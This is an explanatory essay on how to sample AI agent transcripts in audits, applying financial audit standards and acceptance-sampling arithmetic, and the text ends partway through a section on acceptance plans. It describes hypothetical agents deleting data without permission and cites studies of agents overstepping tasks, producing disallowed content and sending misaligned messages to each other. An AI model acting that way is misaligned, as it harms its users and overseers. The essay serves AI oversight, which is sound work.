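# Statistical and Judgmental Sampling in Audits of AI Behaviour and Deployments

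## What reviewing a sample of AI behaviour can and cannot show

Audit sampling means examining some of the items in a large set to reach a conclusion about all of them. Financial auditors sample invoices, factory inspectors sample parts, and people who oversee AI systems sample transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one AI conversation or one agent run, including the tool calls and any reasoning the model wrote down. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a browser or a code interpreter, to carry out a task over many steps.

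Even modest collections are too long to read. Wynne and Ududec (2025), in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, gathered 6,390 transcripts from one set of cybersecurity tests, many of them over 10,000 words. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had about 1,300 to work through when it investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents in 2026. Those often ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help with the analysis, according to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

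Suppose an overseer is responsible for a million agent transcripts from the past month, and the overseer's staff can read 1,000 of them. The transcripts come from 20 deployments, each of which is one AI system used in one setting, with its own users, permissions and safeguards. In 200 of the transcripts, an agent deleted data without permission, but the overseer doesn't know this. What the staff can learn depends on which 1,000 transcripts they read and on what the overseer wants to know.

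### Population, frame and selection

The population is everything the overseer wants to draw a conclusion about, here the million transcripts. The sampling frame is the list the sample comes from, and it may omit part of the population. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI to forecast how often new models would misbehave. Their main frame included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all use by employees, by enterprise customers, or through the programming interface or the coding agent Codex. The researchers say their estimates best describe this filtered slice. An overseer worried about agents that handle company files would learn little from even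 a very large sample of it.

The sampling unit is what the overseer draws and judges. It can be a turn (one message in a conversation), an action such as a tool call, a whole transcript, a user or a deployment.

In a probability sample, every item in the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The chances can differ, as long as the overseer corrects for the differences. In a judgmental selection, the reviewer picks items that seem risky, typical or informative, so nobody knows what chance each item had. In a haphazard selection, the reviewer uses neither a stated rule nor a random device, and instead scrolls through the log and opens whatever stands out. The reviewer may skip long transcripts without noticing, even though the selection can feel random.

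Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, quotes two standard arguments for using a random device to select a sample, which are that it removes personal choice and that it supplies the probabilities that statistical inference depends on. Haphazard selection has neither advantage, and it also doesn't use what the reviewer knows about where problems are likely.

### Three purposes for the same thousand readings

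Reviewers might read a sample of AI behaviour to find violations, to estimate how common they are, or to decide whether to accept a system. Each purpose calls for a different way of choosing the sample.

Random sampling is a very inefficient way to find violations this rare. Suppose 5,000 of the million transcripts involve administrator credentials, and 150 of the 200 deletions happened in those 5,000. An overseer who suspects this and has staff read 1,000 of the 5,000 can expect to find about 30 deletions. If the staff instead read 1,000 transcripts drawn at random from the whole million, they will find 0.2 deletions on average, and about four times in five they will find none.

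Random sampling is better than targeted sampling for estimating the violation rate. The targeted sample contains 30 violations in 1,000 transcripts, or 3%, while the true rate is 0.02%, so using the sample as an estimate overstates the problem 150-fold. The overseer cannot tell from the 30 cases how large this error is, because 995,000 transcripts had no chance of selection. The random sample will probably contain no violations, which is a crude result, but it lets the overseer put a defensible upper limit on the rate.

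To decide whether to accept a system, an overseer needs a tolerable rate, which is the highest violation rate they would accept. If that rate is 1%, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts with no violations is strong evidence for acceptance, because a system with a true rate of 1% would produce such a sample only about once in 23,000 draws. If the tolerable rate is one in 10,000, the same sample provides almost no evidence. In a targeted review, a single disastrous transcript may be reason enough to reject a system, however someone found it. But a targeted selection with no violations supports acceptance only as far as one trusts the reviewer's judgment about where to look.

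Engineers at Meta (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Wink*) first studied hundreds of coding-agent transcripts that users had marked with a "Dislike", to learn what kinds of misbehaviour existed. They then ran automated classifiers over about 42,900 transcripts drawn at random from five weeks of use, and found misbehaviour in about 29%. The disliked transcripts alone could not have produced that figure. But the classifiers' categories came from users' complaints, so the count could miss misbehaviour that users tend not to notice.

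In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a method clearly meant to find failures. Its researchers invent scenarios in which an agent's failure would do harm, run them as simulated deployments, read the results and publish the compelling ones as case studies. This can show that a behaviour exists but not how often it occurs, and presenting the results as case studies does not imply otherwise.

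The two kinds of number can differ widely, as OpenAI's data show. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content on 16.9% of the prompts in Challenging Prompts, a standard OpenAI test made up of real user prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. In ordinary traffic, Williams and colleagues measured 13.7 cases per 100,000 turns, a rate about 1,200 times lower.

The picked prompts did not reliably show whether a new model was better or worse than the last. Among the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, they gave the right direction in seven. The researchers also took a uniform sample of past conversations and had the new model write the next reply, and this method was right in 12. Three of the six misses for the picked prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts but real traffic contained a few failures. Even hard prompts missed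 failures in this category because nobody had picked the right ones. The uniform sample also had a large error for one behaviour, where its forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, mainly, the researchers think, because their simulation did not match real conditions.

### Sampling risk and non-sampling risk

Sampling risk is the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion from the one a full examination would give. If an overseer tolerates at most one violation in 10,000, or 100 in a population of one million, and the true number is 200, a full reading would fail the system. Yet about 82% of random samples of 1,000 would contain no violations, so an overseer who passes the system on a clean sample would wrongly pass it that often. This happens because the sample is too small for so strict a limit, even if nobody makes a mistake. A larger sample would reduce the risk.

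Non-sampling risk is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any reason other than sampling, and reading more transcripts doesn't necessarily reduce it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives an example. A human reviewer labelled 30 transcripts without seeing the automated judges' labels, and disagreed with the judges three times. In all three cases, an agent had edited a file while answering a question, changing only comments, formatted text or a context document. The reviewer treated such edits as immaterial, but the written rubric counted any "editing, creating, or deleting files while answering", and the researchers attributed the disagreements to the reviewer.

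One could agree with the reviewer on the substance, but the rubric would then have to change, and counts from before and after the change would not measure the same thing. The researchers deliberately included many borderline cases, so three in 30 is not a general error rate for human reviewers. But this reviewer would probably have made the same mistake throughout if given all million transcripts.

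The statistician Frederick Mosteller reports a complaint that statisticians had studied sampling errors so intently that they neglected other kinds, which are frequently more important (Mosteller and Elashoff, *Errors*). Overseers of AI face the same temptation, because they have a formula for sampling risk but none for the risk that a reviewer misreads the rubric.

### The choice of unit

The rate of bad behaviour in the overseer's month differs greatly depending on whether one counts actions, transcripts or users. Suppose the average transcript contains 100 actions, the million transcripts come from 10,000 users, and some of the 200 bad transcripts contain more than one deletion.

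| Unit | Total | Number with a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 100,000,000 | 400 | 0.0004% |
| Transcript | 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.02% |
| User | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% |
| Deployment | 20 | 4 | 20% |

All four rates are correct, although the highest is 50,000 times the lowest. A company could advertise the first and a critic could publish the last, both truthfully. Which rate matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing which deployments to restrict needs the bottom row, while someone working out how many customers to notify needs the row above it.

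Published results show the same spread on a smaller scale. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), language models ran competing businesses and emailed each other. Misaligned messages appeared in 59 of 79 agent-runs (an agent-run is one model operating one business in one competition) and in all 20 competitions, so the same emails give a rate of about 75% or 100%, depending on the unit counted. *Gym-Anything* (2026), an analysis of 2,981 agent runs, reports both the average share of a run's steps that show each pattern of behaviour and the share of runs that show it at least once.

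The choice of unit can also change a comparison between systems. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports counts of unsanctioned behaviour, some of which may be mere confusion about the task, for several Claude models in 11 test environments. Opus 4.5 has 532 cases in 8,307 transcripts, about 6%, and Sonnet 4.5 has 2,947 in 33,217, about 9%. All of Opus's cases come from two environments, which also supplied about two thirds of its transcripts, while Sonnet's cases come from nine. If each environment counts equally, Opus's rate falls to just under 2% and Sonnet's stays at about 9%. The gap between the models is therefore much wider for an overseer who wants to know in how many kinds of situation the behaviour occurs than for one who looks at the rate per transcript.

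Sometimes an overseer can sample individual actions but not whole sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's API traffic because the researchers had no reliable way to group requests into sessions. They acknowledge that the sample over-represents deployments that make many calls. Claude classified 0.8% of the sampled actions as apparently irreversible, but that rate doesn't determine how many sessions contain an irreversible action. If every session had 100 actions and irreversible actions occurred independently of one another, about 55% of sessions would contain at least one. If irreversible actions were concentrated in sessions that contained nothing else, 0.8% of sessions would.

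### What "representative" can mean

Overseers who publish results often call their sample representative. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller catalogued the uses of this word in a series of papers from 1979 and 1980. *Statistics and language* counts nine definitions in the series, while *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) uses six. The word can be unsupported praise for the data. It can mean that no selective force was at work, or that the sample is a miniature of the population, with the same proportions. It can also mean that the cases are typical, or that every relevant group appears at least once. Lastly, it can be a placeholder for a method that the writer describes later.

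In a miniature of 1,000 readings, a deployment with 1% of the traffic gets ten, while under coverage it might get 50 if the staff divide their time equally among the 20 deployments. Coverage is often the sensible choice for exploring. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) advise reviewers to oversample rare but critical categories, such as conversations about a mental health crisis, but add that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence.

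*BTS-AgentBench* (2026) reviewed 87 of 1,125 agent runs, taking all 14 that the automatic evaluation had left unverified and one from each remaining stratum (a group of similar items). Of the 87, 31 were failures. The paper states plainly that no proportion in the review estimates an error rate for the population.

As Zhao points out, a random sample need not match its population, just as ten tosses of a fair coin need not give five heads. Baltes and Ralph (2020), in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, treat representativeness as a relation between a sample and a population, judged one characteristic at a time. For a random sample, it depends on the sample's size. The overseer's random sample of 1,000 will represent a deployment with 30% of the traffic rather well, but about 37% of such samples will include nothing from a deployment with 0.1%.

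Zhao prefers to judge a sample by its balance on the relevant features, regardless of how it was drawn. The old objection, from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, is that this requires assumptions about the population that are rarely known to be true. The objection seems serious for AI transcripts, because an overseer can balance a selection on length, deployment and tools, but violations may be associated with a feature that nobody recorded.

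None of these meanings has much to do with the share of items reviewed, which is often the figure people ask for first. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* polled more than 10 million Americans about the presidential election and received 2.4 million replies. It predicted 57% for Alfred Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 62%. *Representation*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, explains that the poll had no sampling error, because the magazine tried to reach everyone in its frame. The prediction was wrong because of the frame itself and because of non-response, as Landon's supporters were more likely to reply.

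Even in a perfectly random sample, the percentage of transcripts read is a misleading guide to the chance of finding a violation. The number read matters more, unless the sample is a sizeable part of the population. Suppose 1% of the transcripts in each of two populations contain a violation. A reviewer who reads 10% of a population of 500, or 50 transcripts, has a 59% chance of seeing no violation. A reviewer who reads 0.1% of a population of a million, or 1,000 transcripts, has about one chance in 23,000 of seeing none.

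## What audit standards allow an auditor to conclude from a sample

Financial auditors follow written rules about what they can conclude from a sample, and many of those rules apply to AI transcripts with little change. International Standard on Auditing 530 (ISA 530) applies in many countries, and national regulators publish their own versions. The Irish version is the Irish Auditing and Accounting Supervisory Authority (IAASA)'s *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022). The British version, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC)'s *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), has the same definitions and requirements. Auditors of American public companies follow *AS 2315* from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress set up to oversee such audits. The rules in *AS 2315* date from 1983.

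These standards deal with two kinds of error. A misstatement is a wrong amount in the accounts. A deviation is a failure to follow a control, such as a rule that large payments need a second signature. In an AI transcript, damage such as an agent deleting data without permission corresponds to a misstatement, and skipping a required confirmation step, which may do no damage, corresponds to a deviation. The PCAOB expects only some deviations to cause misstatements, so an overseer can reasonably tolerate more skipped confirmations than deletions.

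### Two conditions for a statistical sample

Under ISA 530, audit sampling is statistical if the auditor selects items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results, including to measure sampling risk. IAASA classes sampling that fails either condition as non-statistical.

An overseer who reads 1,000 randomly selected transcripts and then decides by feel that the agents are behaving well has taken a non-statistical sample. Evaluating the results with a short probability calculation would make it statistical. If the overseer instead scrolls through the log and opens 100,000 transcripts, the sample is non-statistical whatever calculation follows, because the selection was haphazard. ISA 530 explicitly states that sample size is not a valid way to distinguish statistical from non-statistical sampling.

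A non-statistical sample must still give every item in the population a chance of selection. IAASA accepts haphazard selection for this purpose if the auditor avoids conscious bias, such as skipping items that are hard to find or always taking the first entry on a page. The PCAOB also accepts it for tests of amounts, but its paragraph on testing controls gives random-based selection as its only example.

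Under ISA 530, block selection can rarely be used for audit sampling. It means taking a run of neighbouring items, such as every transcript from one Tuesday, and neighbouring items tend to resemble each other and differ from items elsewhere. Systematic selection, such as taking every 50th item after a random start, can usually be used, but the auditor has to check that the interval doesn't match a pattern in the population. If a scheduled agent starts each batch of 50 runs with the same connection test, an auditor who takes every 50th transcript could select only those tests.

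The PCAOB holds that either statistical or non-statistical sampling can provide sufficient evidence when properly applied, and lets auditors choose between them based on cost and effectiveness. But choosing non-statistical sampling does not justify a smaller sample. Because the same factors determine sample size under both methods, a properly applied non-statistical sample will ordinarily be "comparable to, or larger than" an efficient statistical one.

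In an example from the same standard, an auditor tests a control, can tolerate a deviation rate of 5%, and finds no deviations in 60 items. The auditor may conclude that there is an acceptably low risk of a true rate above 5%. If the 60 items were drawn at random, the auditor can calculate that risk, because a population with 5% deviations would produce 60 clean items about 4.6% of the time. The standard permits the same conclusion if the auditor picked the items haphazardly, but the 4.6% figure then has no basis. The standard gives the two approaches equal standing only "when applied properly", and nobody can tell from the selected items whether a haphazard selection meets that condition.

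With two deviations in the 60, the sample rate is 3.3%, which is still below the tolerable rate. The auditor may still conclude that the risk is too high to pass the population.

The standards also differ on what makes a sample representative. IAASA advises auditors to avoid bias "by choosing sample items which have characteristics typical of the population". *Characteristics of Audit Sampling*, a chapter of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) audit guide, defines a representative sample as one selected without bias, and applies the term only to the sample as a whole, never to single items. The AICPA's definition is better for AI transcripts because a reviewer who looks for typical transcripts will tend to leave out the strange ones, and an agent probably behaves strangely before it does something as harmful as deleting a database.

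### Projecting errors to the population

Both standards require an auditor who finds misstatements in a sample to project them, which means estimating how much error the whole population contains. Correcting only the errors found is not enough. In the PCAOB's worked example, an auditor selects every 20th item from a population of 1,000, for a sample of 50, and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is 5% of the population, so the auditor divides $3,000 by 0.05 and projects an overstatement of $60,000. If the tolerable misstatement were $50,000, this account would fail, even though the auditor had found only $3,000 of error.

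For deviations the auditor needs no separate step, because the rate in the sample is already the estimate for the population.

The equivalent mistake in AI oversight is to report only that a review found one unauthorised deletion and that engineers have fixed it. If the review was a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from a million, one deletion projects to about 1,000. But projection is imprecise when violations are this rare. The overseer's month contained 200 deletions, yet 82% of random samples of this size contain none and project to zero, and about 16% contain exactly one and project to 1,000. No sample of this size can project to 200. The standards allow for this in part by directing auditors to consider sampling risk alongside the projection, and IAASA warns that a projection gives only a broad view of the scale of error.

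When auditors examine every item in a group, they add the violations found there to the total without projecting them. Suppose they read all 400 transcripts from one small deployment and find six violations, then read 600 drawn at random from the other 999,600 and find one. The one violation in the random sample projects to 1,666, and adding the six gives an estimated total of 1,672. An overseer who pooled all seven violations and multiplied by 1,000 would instead report 7,000.

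A developer may dispute a projection by arguing that the error was a one-off. ISA 530 allows an auditor to treat an error as an anomaly and leave it out of the projection, but only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work has shown with a high degree of certainty that the rest of the population is unaffected. The AICPA cautions that an error with an unusual cause may be a sign of other errors with other unusual causes. For example, an agent that deleted files because it guessed at the meaning of a malformed date will probably guess again when another input makes no sense, even if the malformed date never recurs.

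Auditors sometimes can't test an item they have selected. If the item doesn't fit the test, such as a properly cancelled cheque, ISA 530 requires the auditor to replace it. If the item fits but the evidence is missing and no alternative procedure is suitable, the auditor must count it as an error. This rule could change the results of many AI reviews. Suppose an overseer with a tolerable violation rate of 1% samples 1,000 transcripts, finds no violations in 985, and can't assess the other 15 because their tool-call records are missing. Counting those 15 as violations gives a rate of 1.5%, so the system doesn't pass. The PCAOB is more lenient in tests of amounts, where the auditor can ignore missing items if they would not change the result, but it also expects the auditor to consider why they are missing and whether the reason casts doubt on management's integrity.

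### Testing items because they look risky

Auditors often examine items because they look suspicious. The PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, lists three ways to choose what to test: taking all items, taking specific items, and audit sampling. Specific items can be unusual or risk-prone ones, those with a history of error, or all items above a certain amount. Testing specific items is legitimate and often efficient, but it is not audit sampling, and the auditor cannot project the results to the entire population.

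The FRC states this more strongly in the British standard on audit evidence, where it writes that such a selection "does not provide audit evidence concerning the remainder of the population". This seems slightly too strong, since finding no problems in the riskiest transcripts does support some confidence in the rest if one trusts the reviewer's judgment of where the risks are. But the selection doesn't measure how good that judgment is, so the rule is sensible for a report that will be relied on by readers who don't know the reviewer.

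Auditors can still project from a sample restricted to a risky group if they select it at random. Suppose the staff randomly draw 1,000 of the 5,000 transcripts with administrator credentials and find 30 deletions. They can project 150 deletions across the 5,000, but under ISA 530 they can't project beyond that stratum to the other 995,000 transcripts. If they instead pick the 1,000 that look worst and find 60 deletions, they can't project that result beyond the 1,000 they examined.

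Financial auditors can use recorded values to work out the most by which unexamined items could be overstated, but AI overseers mostly have no equivalent for harm. The AICPA describes a company that bought $2 million of equipment and buildings in a year. Five large purchases made up $1.6 million, and 400 small ones made up the other $400,000. The auditor examines all five large purchases. Whether to sample the 400 depends on how much error the auditor can tolerate and how likely error is in the $400,000. If the purchases exist but the records overstate their cost, the overstatement can't exceed $400,000, so an auditor may sometimes reasonably decide not to sample them. A transcript has no recorded value that limits the harm in it, so an overseer who has read the 5,000 riskiest transcripts can't say that the rest contain at most a fifth of the possible harm.

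The AICPA allows auditors to test an automated control just once or a few times if controls over changes to the software are effective, because a computer system processes transactions the same way each time. This approach works for a fixed permission check that blocks an agent from a folder, but not for the agent's own decisions, since a language model can respond differently to the same request, such as by asking for confirmation on one occasion and not on another.

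### Why recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones

A sample can only contain items from the list the auditor draws from. The PCAOB's example is a company that has left some of its debts out of its accounts. An auditor could check every recorded debt without learning anything about the missing ones. To find those, the auditor has to start from a source that includes them, such as payments made after year-end, and check whether each payment settled a debt that should have been recorded. For unrecorded sales, the auditor starts from shipping documents.

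Auditors therefore check the list. IAASA expects them to obtain evidence that the population is complete, and the PCAOB requires them to test the accuracy and completeness of information the company produces, or to test the controls over that information.

An AI overseer who suspects that some agent runs never reached the transcript log should also sample from records kept elsewhere, such as the database's record of deletions, the cloud provider's bills for computing time, or the access system's record of credential use. For example, the overseer's staff can draw deletions at random from the database's record and look for the matching transcripts. If they draw 100 deletions and find transcripts for only 90, no sample of the log, however large, could have supported a conclusion about all the agents' deletions. This method depends on the other record being outside the control of whoever keeps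 the transcript log.

The PCAOB treats omissions of this sort partly as non-sampling risk, in paragraph .11 of its sampling standard. An amendment in the PCAOB's *Release No. 2024-005* (2024) will remove that paragraph's reference to AS 1110, a standard the board is withdrawing as it brings in new rules on quality control at audit firms. The amendment takes effect on 15 December 2026, after the PCAOB postponed an earlier date. The PCAOB (2026) left the new date unchanged when it revised the quality control rules in September. The amendment does not alter the rules on sampling, and the paragraph will still state that good planning and supervision can reduce non-sampling risk to a negligible level. That is optimistic for AI transcripts, because careful reviewers can disagree about whether an edited comment is a violation.

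### The case for judgment

The profession has practical reasons for letting auditors choose the sampling method. According to the PCAOB, statistical sampling costs more because firms have to train staff, design samples that meet the statistical requirements and select the items. Auditors also know their clients and often know which accounts are likely to be wrong. Random selection also works poorly for some populations. In the AICPA's example, an auditor who drew 40 of the 405 purchases at random would miss all five of the large ones about 59% of the time. IAASA notes that for small populations, sampling of any kind may be less efficient than other ways of obtaining evidence.

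These are good reasons to use judgment somewhere in an audit, but weaker reasons to use it to pick the sample. An auditor who knows that five purchases matter most can examine all five and draw at random from the other 400, and the PCAOB recommends taking out the items for which no sampling risk is acceptable. The auditor can also use knowledge of the client to divide the rest into groups. If a population is very small, the auditor can read all of it. A non-statistical sample has to be about as large as a statistical one, so it saves nothing on reading, which is by far the greatest expense with long transcripts. It saves only on training and selection. Those savings could be considerable when auditors pulled invoices from filing cabinets, but an overseer whose transcripts are in a database can draw 1,000 at random with one command.

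Judgmental selection is still better where the overseer has no list to draw from, for instance when a company shows an inspector a few agent runs on its own premises. It also suits an overseer trying to understand how a system works. The AICPA gives the example of an auditor who follows several transactions through the accounting system to learn its design. This isn't sampling, because the auditor doesn't mean to extend the result to other transactions. If the overseer later wants to use the same transcripts to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, the overseer has to meet the requirements for that purpose too.

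### Rules outside company audits

Official bodies that audit things other than company accounts set somewhat different limits on what an auditor can conclude from a sample. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, calls samples that cannot support conclusions about a population "nongeneralizable", and its reports routinely warn readers of this limit. The 2018 revision of its *Government Auditing Standards* advises that statistical sampling generally gives stronger evidence when auditors need a representative sample, and that targeted selection can be effective when they have identified specific risk factors. This is close to the PCAOB's position, but the GAO's practice of putting the label in the published report is an improvement, because a company's audit report does not tell readers how the auditor chose the invoices.

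ISO 19011 is the international guideline for auditing management systems, such as those for product quality or information security. Its 2018 edition covers both judgment-based and statistical sampling. It states that judgment-based sampling relies on the audit team's competence and experience, and has the drawback of providing no statistical estimate of the uncertainty in the team's findings.

The European Union is stricter, at least for the national authorities that audit spending from its regional funds. Under Regulation 2021/1060, which governs the 2021–2027 funds, an authority may use a non-statistical method only if the population has fewer than 300 sampling units, and it must then select at least 10% of the units at random. Because selection is random, such a sample falls short of ISA 530's definition of statistical sampling only in how the authority evaluates it. For the previous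 funding period, covered by the European Commission's 2017 guidance to audit authorities, the minimum was 5% of the operations and 10% of the spending.

A minimum percentage is a poor guarantee because the number of items read matters more than the share. With a 10% minimum, an overseer would read 30 of 300 units. If 27 of the 300 contained an error, a random sample of that size would still contain no errors about one time in 20. For a million transcripts, the same minimum would require the overseer to read 100,000.

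### What large audit firms do

*Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the sampling experts at the head offices of six international firms, including the four largest. For tests of controls, three firms used statistical methods and three used non-statistical ones. For tests of amounts, four used statistical methods and two used non-statistical ones.

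The samples were small. Firms testing controls typically expected no deviations, set a tolerable deviation rate of 5% to 10%, and aimed for 90% to 95% confidence, though one firm went as low as 60% confidence. The typical figures lead to samples of 22 to 59 items. In tests of amounts, most samples had 10 to 100 items, and confidence levels ranged from 30% to about 95%. One firm used 30% when other tests were effective and the risk of error was already low.

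An AI overseer should not copy these sizes. If 200 of a million transcripts contain a deletion, a random sample of 59 will include none of them 98.8% of the time. A small sample is enough for an auditor because it is one piece of evidence among many, and because the tolerable rate refers to missed procedures, most of which do no harm. The PCAOB warns in a footnote that risk levels from sampling in other fields may not suit auditing, for the first of these reasons. Equally, audit risk levels may not suit an overseer who has only the transcripts, because all the assurance has to come from them.

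Five of the six firms permitted haphazard selection in tests of controls, and only one of those five required a larger sample when it was used. All six used it in tests of amounts, and three of them required a larger sample. The AICPA's guide suggests an increase of between 10% and 50%. A larger sample does not correct selection bias, so it is a poor remedy if reviewers are avoiding the long transcripts. Christensen and colleagues cite evidence that auditors struggle to pick unbiased samples without a random device, and point out that drawing a random sample in a spreadsheet is easy.

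The firms had the most trouble handling the errors they found. All of them generally required auditors to project errors, but one expert reported that teams sometimes fail to project an error because it looks small in the sample. Another expert thought most auditors could not recalculate a projection by hand. One firm prohibited its auditors from treating errors as anomalies. At another, auditors did so in somewhat less than half of the cases where they sampled amounts, which is hard to reconcile with ISA 530's description of anomalies as "extremely rare". They didn't have to consult anyone outside the team before doing so.

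When a control test turned up a deviation, two firms allowed the auditor to double the sample and pass the control if no more appeared. This raises the risk of passing an unreliable control. With a sample of 22 items and a tolerable deviation rate of 10%, a control that fails 10% of the time has a 9.8% chance of passing on a clean first sample. If auditors may also pass it after one deviation followed by 22 clean items, the chance is 12.2%. An expert at another firm said the firm typically doesn't expand the sample, because more deviations are likely to appear.

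The survey is more than ten years old and records what six experts said about their firms' policies, which may differ from what audit teams do. Still, it shows that firms under nearly identical standards adopted quite different practices, so an AI developer that promises only to follow audit standards on sampling leaves largely open how it will sample.

### What an AI auditor may write

What the overseer can report depends on how the staff chose the transcripts. The sentences in the table are about unauthorised deletions in the month under review. They refer to logged transcripts because a selection from the log can't support a statement about everything the agents did unless the staff have tested the log for completeness.

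| Selection | Transcripts with a deletion | Sentence the auditor may write |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drawn at random from all 1,000,000 | 0 | "If 0.3% or more of the logged transcripts contained a deletion, a random sample of this size would be clean less than 5% of the time." |
| 1,000 drawn at random from the 5,000 with administrator credentials | 30 | "We estimate that 150 of the 5,000 logged administrator transcripts contain a deletion. We have no estimate for the other 995,000." |
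| All 5,000 with administrator credentials | 150 | "We read every logged administrator transcript and found a deletion in 150. We did not examine the other 995,000." |
| 1,000 picked haphazardly from all 1,000,000 | 1 | "We estimate that about 1,000 logged transcripts contain a deletion, provided our selection was unbiased. We cannot calculate the sampling risk." |
| The 1,000 that reviewers thought riskiest | 60 | "We found a deletion in 60 of the 1,000 logged transcripts that we judged riskiest. This is not an estimate of the overall rate." |
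| The 1,000 that reviewers thought riskiest | 0 | "We found no deletions in the 1,000 logged transcripts that we judged riskiest. We draw no conclusion about the rest." |

An overseer could write "We reviewed a sample of 1,000 transcripts and found no deletions" whether staff drew the transcripts at random, picked them haphazardly or chose the ones they found most suspicious. Many readers will assume a random draw, so the overseer should say how staff chose the transcripts in the same sentence as the result.

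## What a small clean sample proves: the arithmetic of acceptance sampling

An auditor who finds no violations in 1,000 random transcripts may report an upper limit of 0.3% on the violation rate. If a fraction p of all transcripts contain a violation, one random draw is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.299% for n = 1,000.

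When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so the limit is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges surgeons to remember the rule when they read reports of more than 30 patients who had operations without complications. A surgeon with 60 operations and no deaths can rule out only death rates above about 5%.

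| Clean random transcripts | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three | Violations per million at the exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% | 113,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 48,700 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 9,940 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 998 |

In the overseer's month, 0.02% of the transcripts contain a deletion. Bringing the limit down to 0.02% takes about 15,000 clean transcripts, but a random sample of that size would contain three deletions on average and would be clean only 5% of the time. A sample large enough to prove a limit is likely to be clean only if the system's true rate is far below that limit.

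The 5% describes chance in drawing the sample, not the probability that the true rate exceeds the limit. That probability also depends on what the overseer knew before reading any transcripts. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that this prior knowledge is especially valuable when no failures have been seen, partly because the standard ways of expressing ignorance conflict. After 1,000 clean transcripts, the upper limit is 0.30% if the overseer began by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and 0.19% if the overseer began with the Jeffreys prior, another common choice.

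The same paper warns that cautious limits can backfire in later calculations, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several of them compounds the pessimism. Suppose the overseer's 20 deployments have equal traffic and the staff read 50 clean transcripts from each. The limit for each deployment is 5.8%, so the average for the whole month is also 5.8%, whereas pooling the 1,000 transcripts gives a limit of 0.3%. The average is far too high because using it amounts to assuming that the staff were unlucky in all 20 deployments at once.

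For a published audit, the plain limit still seems better than one that includes prior knowledge. Readers may not share the overseer's prior, and a developer's prior about its own system is likely to be generous.

The formula (1 − p)^n also assumes an infinite pool of transcripts. Reviewers draw without replacement, so each clean transcript they remove slightly raises the share of violations among the rest. With D violations among N transcripts, the exact chance of a clean sample is the hypergeometric probability, (N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) and so on for n factors. For a sample of 1,000 transcripts from a million, this lowers the upper limit of about 3,000 violations by about two. The correction matters when the sample is a large share of the population. If a small deployment produced 500 transcripts and the staff read 200 without finding a violation, they could rule out eight or more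 violations in the 500 with the simple formula and six or more with the exact one.

### Reviewers who miss violations

These limits assume that reviewers recognise every violation in the transcripts they read. If a reviewer's sensitivity is s, each random transcript produces a finding with probability p × s, so the chance of no findings is (1 − ps)^n and the sample size needed is about 3/(ps). For a tolerable rate of 5%, an overseer needs 59 clean transcripts if review is perfect, 74 if reviewers catch 80% of violations and 119 if they catch half. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reached almost the same sizes for checking AI test suites.

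In the PCAOB's example of 60 clean items, the risk of wrongly passing the control (the risk of incorrect acceptance) rises from 4.6% to 8.6% if the auditor misses one deviation in five.

The adjustment assumes that someone checks each apparent violation and discards the false alarms. It also treats s as an average over all kinds of violation. If the reviewers recognise every deletion made with an ordinary command but none made by a script that an agent wrote, no number of clean readings puts an upper limit on how common scripted deletions are.

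### Acceptance plans

Manufacturers needed a way to judge goods they could not test in full. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but shipping them untested could have been disastrous in battle. Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, reasoned that an inspector should draw a random sample from each lot, or batch, and use the result to accept or reject the whole lot.

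A simple plan has two numbers, written (n, c). The inspector draws n items at random, counts the defective ones, and accepts the lot if there are c or fewer. For a large lot with defect rate p, the chance of acceptance is the binomial probability of c or fewer defects in n draws:

P(accept) = Σ (k = 0 to c) [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

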